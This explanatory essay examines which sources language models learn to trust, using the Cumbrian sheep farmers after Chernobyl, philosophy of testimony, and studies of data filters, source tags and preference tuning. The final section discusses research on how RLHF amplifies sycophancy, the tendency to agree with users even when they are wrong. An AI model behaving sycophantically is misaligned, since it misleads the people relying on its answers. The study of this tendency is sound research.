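# Which experts a language model learns to defer to, and why it matters

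## How people identify experts, and how some experts go unheard

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a large collection of documents. People now bring it questions they once took to doctors, reference books and search engines. The documents disagree with one another, as do the web pages and messages a model reads while it answers, so any answer relies on some sources more than others, even if nobody intended it to. When a hearer treats what a person or institution says as a reason to believe it, philosophers call it testimony. They have long asked how hearers tell good testimony from bad. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Hearers can also overlook people who do know, as in a much-discussed case from the hills of north-west England.

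### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British uplands. Ministers and scientists at first dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Nisbet (2026) explains the choice of three weeks in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Lambs excrete about half their caesium every 12 days. Samples from the Cumbrian fells had shown 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram of meat, and the official limit was 1,000. A lamb at that level would fall below the limit in about a week if it swallowed no more caesium, so three weeks seemed more than enough.

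The scientists wrongly expected the soil to lock up the caesium, as the lowland clays in their studies had done. Caesium stays mobile in acid, peaty upland soil, so the grass took it up again and the lambs went on eating it. On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite, and the last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012. Nisbet counts around 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep under the original restrictions, while the sociologist Brian Wynne earlier put the number of farms at over 4,000.

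Much of what outsiders know about the farmers' side comes from the in-depth interviews in Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). Officials had told farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the cleaner valley grass. Hill farms have very little of this grass, and one farmer said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's breeding. Another recalled an official who expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw, but the farmer had never known a sheep to eat straw.

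The scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. They spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots of fell to compare the sheep from each plot. The farmers warned them that sheep used to roaming open hillsides would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

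Wynne credits the farmers with knowing about sheep, grazing and how to run a hill farm, but they had no rival forecast about the soil chemistry. Some ecologists said afterwards that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government. If so, people with scientific training went unheard too.

Farmers and scientists also disagreed about where the caesium came from. Many farmers suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills and the authorities had kept a good deal secret. The scientists pointed to the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout but about ten to one in old Sellafield material, because caesium-134 decays much faster. For at least a year they said this clearly ruled out Sellafield. Later they conceded that only about half of the caesium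 had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Wynne argues that the form of the farmers' knowledge largely explains why nobody consulted them on the matters they did understand. Hill farmers pass their craft on by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and nobody had written it down, while the scientists recognised knowledge that was documented and standardised. The scientists also averaged their measurements over areas large enough to hide the differences between farms in a single valley, so their model had no place for the details that farmers could have supplied. This explanation rests mostly on interviews with the people who felt ignored, so it is better evidence of what the scientists overlooked than of what they were thinking.

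The case also does not show how often local people know better. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of research modelled on the Cumbrian study, describes interviews in which residents had great difficulty with the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

### How far a source's word should move a hearer

Suppose that a ministry scientist has no idea whether fenced sheep will lose condition and puts the chance at 50%. A farmer says that they will. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Write H for the claim and S for the event that the source asserts it:

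$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds on the claim after hearing the source, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that the source would assert it if it is false. This ratio measures the source's credibility weight, which is how far the source's word moves the hearer's answer or stated probability, other things equal.

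If the farmer is right about 90% of such yes-or-no questions, whether the true answer is yes or no, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. Even odds become nine to one, and the scientist should now believe the claim at 90%. If the scientist treats the farmer as someone who is right 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5, and belief rises by ten percentage points, to 60%, when it should have risen by forty. The error is also large if the scientist starts out sceptical. From a prior of 20%, the correct weight leads to 69% and the reduced weight to 27%. At the reduced weight, it would take six farmers, each reaching the same view independently, to shift the scientist's belief at least as much as one farmer given the correct weight.

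The 90% figure applies only to this farmer on this kind of question. The same farmer might do no better than chance on questions about isotope ratios, and the right weight would then be a likelihood ratio of 1, which would not change anyone's belief. The correct weight for a farmer or a scientist therefore depends on the person and the kind of question.

### The novice's problem

The formula takes the source's reliability as an input, which a non-expert hearer generally has to guess. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers the hardest version of this problem, in which two people who both claim expertise contradict each other in front of a novice who has no opinions in the field that he would trust to settle the matter. Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and has the skill to apply them to new questions, so someone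 widely regarded as an expert may not be one. The novice can still defer, meaning he can adopt one side's view because of who holds it, without checking the content. But he needs a reason to choose that side, and Goldman examines five kinds of evidence that might provide one.

The first kind of evidence is the experts' arguments, though a novice can seldom judge their premises or how strongly these support the conclusion. He can notice when one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman allows that this is some sign of superior knowledge. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more.

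Agreement among other experts looks like stronger evidence, and Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show when it is worth nothing. Let X and Y both assert H. Their joint weight is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

where X and Y stand for the two assertions. If Y is a guru's blind follower, Y repeats whatever X says whether it is true or false, both halves of the second fraction equal 1, and Y adds nothing. Blindness need not be total. A follower who echoes X 80% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong also contributes a factor of 1. Extra voices count only so far as they would have caught an error that the first voice missed. A small group of independent and reliable people can therefore outweigh a crowd.

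Goldman treats credentials and the appraisals of other experts as a further form of agreement, since people award a degree when a candidate has mastered the methods and accepted the facts that they consider fundamental. A credential can therefore reflect the certifiers' blind spots as well as their knowledge. Outsiders can often get evidence about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. A bias common to a whole field is much harder for outsiders to see, because the experts they would consult about it share it.

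That leaves track record, meaning how often a source's past claims turned out to be true, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of those claims without knowing the subject, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check at another. Today only someone who knows astronomy can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Similarly, a person who understands nothing about engines can see that the car starts after the mechanic has worked on it.

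The Cumbrian farmers were novices about radiation, and they reasoned much as Goldman recommends. The experts had first said that there would be no effects, then that the effects would last three weeks. They were wrong both times and didn't admit it, so the farmers saw little reason to believe them about Sellafield. The farmers also considered who employed the scientists. This was sensible reasoning, and it led many of them to a conclusion that was about half right.

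While it learns, a language model is roughly in the position of someone who has only text to read, and such a reader is worse off than Goldman's novice. The reader can easily find arguments, degrees and institutional affiliations, because people write them down, and can find interests where a funder is named. Agreement is easy to count but hard to interpret, because forty pages that copy one press release can look much like forty separate findings. Track records are harder still to assess, since the forecast and the outcome must both have been written down and the reader must connect them.

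The ministry's three-week forecast passes that test. The farmers' warning about the fences nearly failed it, because the scientists quietly dropped the trial and the warning might have gone unrecorded if a sociologist had not asked about it. A model that can search the web while it answers has more evidence, though search results are also mostly text. Written records therefore preserve the evidence Goldman rates highest unevenly, and that evidence is probably scarcest for people who work by craft and talk.

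### Knowing the work and speaking the language

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, re-examined the Cumbrian case, along with several others, to illustrate a general theory of expertise. They avoid the phrase "lay expertise", which other writers had used for knowledge like the farmers', because a layman is by definition not an expert, and these farmers were experts without certificates. Collins and Evans call such people experience-based experts. "Local expert" is a convenient name for the kind discussed here, someone whose reliable knowledge comes from long practice in a place or with a condition, often without credentials. Experience alone does not make someone an expert, since a person can draw up horoscopes for decades without gaining reliable knowledge.

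Collins and Evans draw their main distinction from their own work as sociologists. A sociologist who studies physicists has to learn enough physics to hold an interesting conversation with them, but rarely learns enough to do physics research. Collins and Evans call the ability to converse interactional expertise and the ability to add to the field contributory expertise. The farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists had. They lacked interactional expertise in the scientists' field, so they could not explain what they knew in terms the scientists would recognise.

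Collins and Evans argue that only one side has to learn the other's language for two groups to combine their knowledge. In Cumbria, the scientists could have done this, or an intermediary might have translated. In San Francisco, AIDS activists mastered the vocabulary of clinical research, and researchers began to listen to them.

Later events in the uplands fit this account. According to Nisbet, farmers came to trust the scientists from a nearby research institute who lived in the area, spoke plainly and were open about uncertainty. Farmers also helped the monitoring teams and discussed the measurements with them, though they never stopped distrusting central government.

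A person can have either of the two abilities without the other. A well-read journalist can sound more like a radiation ecologist than a shepherd who has gathered sheep off the fell for forty years does. A reader who judges knowledge by command of the vocabulary will overrate the journalist and underrate the shepherd on the questions where the shepherd is the better guide.

### Low weight, mistaken weight and injustice

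A hearer who gives a speaker little weight is not necessarily at fault, because some speakers deserve little. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) says that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. A speaker who gets less credibility than the evidence supports has a credibility deficit, and one who gets more has a credibility excess. Fricker's example of excess is an overworked family doctor whose patients ask specialist questions and assume the answers are sound. A farmer who knows nothing about isotopes suffers no deficit when their opinion on isotope ratios persuades nobody.

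Fricker reserves the term testimonial injustice for credibility deficits caused by prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her central example is the trial of Tom Robinson, a black man in Alabama in 1935, in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The defence shows that whoever beat the alleged victim led with the left fist, and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The white jurors still convict him. On Fricker's reading, they sincerely fail to believe him because their prejudice governs how they hear him.

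Fricker contrasts this with the case of an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in her specialism, she discounts what he says. He is in fact a fellow ethicist who works in a medical department. He receives less credibility than he should, but Fricker sees no testimonial injustice because the error is innocent. She also sees none in a variant where the search was hopelessly careless, since she thinks that hearer has been stupid but has not wronged him as a knower.

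Hearers have to judge speakers quickly, so they must rely on generalisations about kinds of people, such as local family doctors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker considers such generalisations unavoidable and useful when they are reliable. A generalisation is prejudiced when it disparages a group and someone holds on to it against the evidence because of an ethically bad feeling about that group.

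Testimonial discounting means giving a source less weight than its reliability on the matter warrants, whether from prejudice, carelessness, innocent error or any other cause. This makes it a broader notion than injustice, and a more practical one for studying language models. A researcher can compare the weight a model gives a source with how often the source is right, without settling the disputed question of whether a program can hold a prejudice.

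The scientists in Cumbria certainly discounted the farmers on grazing and on the bentonite trial. This was an injustice in Fricker's sense if they acted out of contempt for farmers, but not if they were merely following a professional habit of looking for documents. Interviews with farmers cannot settle which it was. In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2017) stresses that testimonial injustice is always unintended, though usually culpable to some degree. She also accepts a structural form of it described by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In Anderson's example, nobody has updated a court's list of expert witnesses for years, so the same older white men keep testifying while other equally qualified people are never called. Fricker calls this form pre-emptive because nobody seeks the speaker's view in the first place. The advice about valley grass looks like an example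 of this, but on the bentonite trial the farmers did speak and the scientists ignored them.

Fricker holds that credibility excess does not normally wrong anyone, because credibility is not a limited good like money, which one person can have only at another's expense. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) disputes this and argues that credibility can be finite, so that excesses can wrong people as deficits do. Arithmetic supports the objection when two sources contradict each other. Suppose the farmer, whom the hearer gives the full 90% credibility, says that fenced sheep will lose condition, and an official says that they will not. If the official is right about sheep 60% of the time, and the two err independently, the odds favour the farmer by 9 to 1.5, a probability of 86%. If the hearer instead treats the official as right 99% of the time, the odds fall to 9 to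 99, and the hearer gives the farmer's claim a probability of 8%. The hearer still gives the farmer's own word its full weight, so the farmer loses entirely because of the official's excess credibility.

### Where a model's weights come from, and how far they reach

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and it can also learn which sources other writers quote, correct or ridicule. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the answers that human or AI raters prefer, often with the help of a reward model, a second model that learns from the raters' choices how to score answers. Developers write some explicit rules about sources, but they don't specify a number for how much weight a hill farmer's word should get against a ministry's. They also check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its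 stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. Of the claims to which a calibrated model gives 70% confidence, seven in ten are true. Calibration is measured over a whole batch of claims, which leaves open whether a calibrated model that honestly reports its confidence can still discount a community.

A person who underrates farmers does so only in their own conversations, and other people may not share the bias, but a widely used model applies the same weights in every conversation where the question comes up. "DevDay 2026 Recap" (OpenAI, September 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. "Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says" (PPC Land, October 2026) reported that Google's assistant had passed a billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added together. Still, if one OpenAI user in ten thousand asked in a given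 week about a matter on which its models discount the people who know best, 120,000 people would get an answer with the same bias, though the wording would vary with the question and the model version.

Goldman's point about followers applies to those people as well. If they repeat the model's answers, someone who asks around will hear the same view from many people and may mistake it for independent agreement. The farmers could at least meet the scientists who were wrong about them, in village halls and on their own land, and over the years some of those scientists learned from them.

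## Training data: whose writing is kept and which sources a model learns to trust

Developers start with far more text than they want to use for pretraining. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a great deal of spam, pornography and repeated boilerplate. Developers run this text through programs called quality filters and train only on the pages that pass. These filters can remove a community's knowledge before the model learns which sources to trust. From the remaining pages, the model can then learn to rely on some sources more than others, in ways that researchers only partly understand.

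### Filters modelled on Wikipedia and the news

OpenAI used a classifier to filter web pages for training GPT-3, which it released in 2020. It gave the classifier random web pages and samples of text it considered good, and the classifier learned to score new pages by their resemblance to the good samples. The good samples came from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. Large British and American news sites were among the most common sources of those shared pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description to find out whose writing it favoured.

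They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School papers cover similar subjects everywhere, and each paper can be matched to census data by the school's location. For 968 of the schools, the researchers used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. On a 100-point scale, an extra 14 percentage points of urban population was associated with one extra point, as was a doubling of local home values, so a paper from an entirely rural county would score about seven points below one from an entirely urban county. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

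Subject and style made more difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces containing first- or second-person pronouns scored five points lower. People who know something from experience tend to say "I", as the Cumbrian farmers did in their interviews, so this filter would give first-person testimony a lower score whatever its content.

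These preferences would matter less if the favoured writing were more accurate. Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference in its scores. They also ran it on 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. Its scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) but depended heavily on which question the candidate was answering.

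In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used software to extract the owners' occupations and locations from these pages, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. They compared which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth, or dropped only the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation or location, about 10% of each group's pages would fall in the top tenth and about 10% in the bottom tenth. The GPT-3-style filter put 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. A filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, like the one Meta used for its first LLaMA model, put 25% of quilters' pages in the bottom tenth.

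Some of those low scores may be deserved, since a home inspector who knows a great deal about damp and wiring may have a website that is mostly an advertisement. The effect of technical vocabulary is harder to excuse. Pages that used more of their occupation's own vocabulary scored higher in occupations that a filter already favoured, but scored no higher, or even lower, in the occupations with the lowest scores.

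The study found mixed evidence of a bias towards the powerful. Pages from lower-prestige occupations scored slightly lower, but individuals' pages survived slightly more often than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. The clearest geographical effect came from filters meant only to keep English text. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and in others the software had misclassified the names of local people, places and products as another language.

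### What newer training sets keep

Developers of open training sets have since moved from selecting text that resembles Wikipedia to selecting text that seems educational. FineWeb-Edu, a prominent example, is drawn from FineWeb, a very large collection of filtered web pages. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct model rated 410,000 web samples from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational), and that developers trained a small classifier on those ratings to score the whole collection. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and lowering the threshold to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion.

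Another widely used set, DCLM, selects pages that resemble either examples of an assistant following instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports good results from a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss multilingual model, reports using FineWeb-Edu and a version of DCLM filtered with the same educational classifier. Different models can therefore be trained on text selected by one classifier, which could easily score a clear explanation by someone who has never kept sheep above a shepherd's notes.

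*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English, appears in 12 open training sets. Software identified it in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a subset selected for educational content, so the selection reduced its share about thirtyfold. The true shares may be smaller. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts the software had flagged in another set and found that most contained no features of the variety. Many of the texts that did contain them seemed to come from people who weren't native speakers, including companies imitating the style in advertising.

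The same researchers tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. The African American Language texts were about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the gap, since some filters favour longer documents. Most filters treated transcripts of natural conversation better than song lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so even a less strict filter would have kept little natural speech.

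Geography is harder to audit, because few web pages record where their authors live. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used web addresses to try to estimate the region of all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. They could assign a region to only a quarter of the documents and warn that the labels are rough. The largest group was English pages linked to Britain, with 1.33 billion documents, while there were 546 Chichewa pages linked to Malawi, where Chichewa is the national language.

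Even these counts can overstate how well a region is represented. In a third of the 5,954 combinations of language and region that the researchers examined closely, one website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, one website supplied all of them. That website was typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated text, so a model trained on its pages may learn a region's language from text that nobody there wrote.

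### Teaching trust with random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first posted in 2023, tested whether training can make a model learn statements more readily from some sources than from others. They worked mainly with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

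The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. They then wrote short definitions linking an alias to a person, each starting with one of two random six-letter tags. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. The tags stood for two sources, and because they were random strings, the model could not have learned to trust or distrust either one beforehand.

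In stage one, the model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases, all as separate documents. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named. For example, if it said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". When a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers described somebody else. A definition might say that abc was Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. Treating a definition as true therefore helped the model predict the answers only if the definition had the reliable tag.

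In stage two, the model trained on definitions of new aliases for new people. This time there were no questions, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had come with the reliable tag. It had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition about equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

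The effect was small but held up over 20 runs, each with a different random seed and new tags and aliases. It became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in three other families of language model. When each tag was right only half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them.

The result was more worrying in a variation where one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%. The model now absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. The source's reputation outweighed this evidence about the individual statements, although favouring the reliable tag would have been right if the model had known only the tags.

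The researchers could not explain one result. They gave some stage-two definitions a third tag that the model had never seen, then asked it directly for the name behind each alias. The model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. Perhaps stage one mainly taught distrust, which affected the unreliable tag most and an unknown tag least. This is only a guess, and when the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The two-stage result at least gives no reason to assume that a model discounts a source simply because it is unfamiliar.

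### Two explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The gradient-alignment hypothesis concerns the way a model learns. For each training text, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how the model's error on that text would change with each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Suppose the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ to learn a definition with gradient $g_d$. Its error $L_q$ on a related question, with gradient $g_q$, then changes by approximately

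$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, (g_d \cdot g_q)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at the question. The hypothesis is that stage one aligns the gradients for the reliable tag more closely with those of the matching questions.

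The researchers measured this alignment for new definitions before the model had trained on them, and it was indeed greater for those with the reliable tag. Training in small batches is thought to encourage alignment, and the effect weakened as they made the batches larger. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything else, so this evidence is less convincing than the first.

The selective-retrieval hypothesis proposes that a model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learns to draw on the reliable place when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity during a question about that alias. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, so the model was probably not recalling the tag and then using it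 to determine whether to rely on the definition. It might still have learned to retrieve only from the place where reliable definitions are stored, without any record of why.

Questioning a model may not be enough to correct which sources it trusts. If training gives a source less weight, the model may learn less of what that source said and keep no record of having discounted it.

### From random tags to web addresses

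*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the tag experiment as the model inferring a source's reliability from how well it explains other training data. On that reading, a source counts as reliable if it is consistent with the rest of the text, whether or not it is true. Suppose that hundreds of pages from 1986 repeated the Ministry of Agriculture's three-week forecast and only a few recorded that it had failed. The forecast would match most of the other documents, so a model could learn to trust the ministry. This is Goldman's problem of the guru's followers, arising in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of the same danger with conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

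They also describe their datasets as toys, and real pretraining differs from their experiment in several ways. Leading models are far larger than Pythia, which should strengthen the effect, but developers train them in much larger batches, which might weaken it. The biggest difference is that each definition in the experiment began with a clear label. Developers usually strip out web pages' addresses and train on the plain text, so the model has to infer the source from bylines, citations and style.

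A model does learn something from those cues. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that models available in early 2025 could identify which kinds of source were more trustworthy, but often repeated claims from the least trustworthy ones. The models generally did worse on real news articles than on invented documents with very different styles. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that good and bad sources were harder to tell apart among the news articles because their styles were similar.

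Some researchers have tried putting source labels back into the training data. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model could also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of one trained on 50% more text. Adding a website's name to a question also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Meaningless codes also worked in place of the names during training, which suggests that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The random tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment served the same purpose.

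Later studies qualify this result. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses made training more efficient but quality scores and topic labels did not. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels became worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short extract. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping location labels on news articles and recommended that developers stop discarding them.

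Labels could help models judge track records, but a website's name is a crude guide to the reliability of any one writer. For example, experienced shepherds might write one in ten posts about sheep on a farming forum and be right 90% of the time, while everyone else is right half the time. The average post would then be right 54% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 54 to 46, or about 1.2. The ratio for the shepherds' own posts would be 9. A model that learned only the forum's average, even accurately, would give its best-informed members almost no weight.

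### Knowledge that people seldom write down

Better filters and labels cannot help when there is no text, as is often the case for crafts like hill farming, which people pass on by word of mouth.

The gap is widest where a whole language is rarely written online. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the strength of 7,613 living languages with their presence in digital sources such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia. It measures strength by the number of first-language speakers and how securely the language passes from one generation to the next. The paper contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little digital content, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large digital presence.

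About 2,000 languages, or 27%, were strong in daily life but weak online. Khanna and Li call them "Invisible Giants" and describe them as having millions of speakers, which overstates what their method shows. They divided languages at the median on each measure, so a giant only has to be stronger in daily life than half of the world's languages, many of which are very small. The online measure also leaves out private messages, where people may write these languages every day, but this matters less here because private messages don't normally become public training text.

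A model may still hold plenty of information about people who speak such a language, but outsiders will have written most of it. Asked about farming in a Malawian district, it can draw on agency reports and research papers in English, but perhaps on very little by the farmers themselves. Lacking a farmer's knowledge is different from distrusting it. If a point was missing from the training data, the model might never mention it to other users, yet give it full weight when a farmer types it into the conversation. Whether models give such people's words proper weight is a separate question, which researchers have tested with village forecasters and holders of Indigenous knowledge.

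### When answers become training text

Khanna and Li expect the gap between languages to reinforce itself. If models work badly in a language, its speakers have a reason to use another one online. They then write less in their own language, and the next models have less of it to learn from. The argument is plausible, but the data come from a single period, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the gap is growing.

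A more direct loop starts when people publish what models write and developers train new models on it. Rare knowledge is especially vulnerable. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains a certain fact about hill sheep, and that a model reproduces facts as often as it met them. If the next model trains on 10,000 documents written by the first, the chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

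A fact that appears in one document in a hundred would have almost no risk of disappearing. Once a fact has disappeared, later models trained only on this text cannot recover it.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran such a loop for ten rounds with small models and text from Wikipedia. In each round, the models wrote the text they would train on next, and the researchers measured how well the models could still predict real Wikipedia articles. The researchers kept the total amount of text the same and either gave it all to one model or divided it among two, four or sixteen. With several models, they pooled the output and divided it again for the next round.

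The single model did best for the first two or three rounds, then deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over all ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in each round slowed the decline, but less than dividing the data did. A single model deteriorated even more in tests with larger models. All the models were tiny by current standards, and developers of commercial models keep adding human writing, so the experiment is better evidence of how the loop works than of how fast it would run.

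The loop could also change which sources a model trusts, though Hodel and West did not test this. Suppose 60 pages repeat a ministry's view on a question, 40 repeat the farmers' view, and a model always gives the more common answer. If people publish 100 of its answers, the ministry's share rises from 60% to 80% (160 of 200 pages) without any new evidence. A later model that judges sources by their agreement with other documents would have more reason to trust the ministry over the farmers.

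Developers already use one such loop to choose training data. They used Llama's ratings to train the classifier that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu, and they train newer models on those pages. If Llama underrates a kind of writing, the newer models' training data includes less of it.

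## Preference tuning: how human ratings can change whom a model defers to

In preference tuning, raters typically choose between two answers to the same question, and the reward model is trained on their choices. Suppose one answer gives the Ministry of Agriculture's view about fenced sheep and the other gives the farmers' view. The rater's choice helps determine which group the model will defer to, even though the rater may know nothing about the subject.

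### How a small preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how preference tuning changes a model's behaviour. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference tuning with human raters. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

Tuning rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for drifting away from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the best compromise gives each answer y the probability

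$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the answer's probability before tuning, $r(y)$ is its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The penalty for drifting is proportional to β, so a small β means strong tuning. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a value of 0.2 here is 5 in their notation.)

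Suppose that half of a model's starting answers to some question agree with official guidance, and that these receive 0.4 more reward than the rest. At β = 0.2, tuning multiplies the odds of agreeing with the guidance by $e^{0.4/0.2}$, or about 7.4. The share of answers that agree then rises from 50% to about 88%.

Even a weak preference among raters can have this effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for turning choices into rewards, a gap of 0.4 means that raters pick the official side in about 60% of comparisons. Tuning has turned that 60–40 split among raters into an 88–12 split among answers. The effect also depends on how strongly the model's answers favored one side before tuning. A starting share of 10% would rise to 45%, but one of 98% could only rise to 99.7%.

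The same reasoning covers any behaviour that can be measured in an answer. If g is 1 when an answer shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, tuning changes the behaviour's frequency by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and here we compute it over the starting model's answers. When tuning is weak, the change is approximately the covariance of g with the reward itself, divided by β. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it receive higher rewards on average.

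Strong tuning can break this simple rule. Suppose every answer on the official side earns 0.4, while nine in ten opposing answers earn nothing and the tenth earns 1. The official side has the higher average, and its share rises from 50% to 53% at β = 2. But under stronger tuning, at β = 0.2, it falls from 50% to 32% because the few excellent opposing answers get so much weight.

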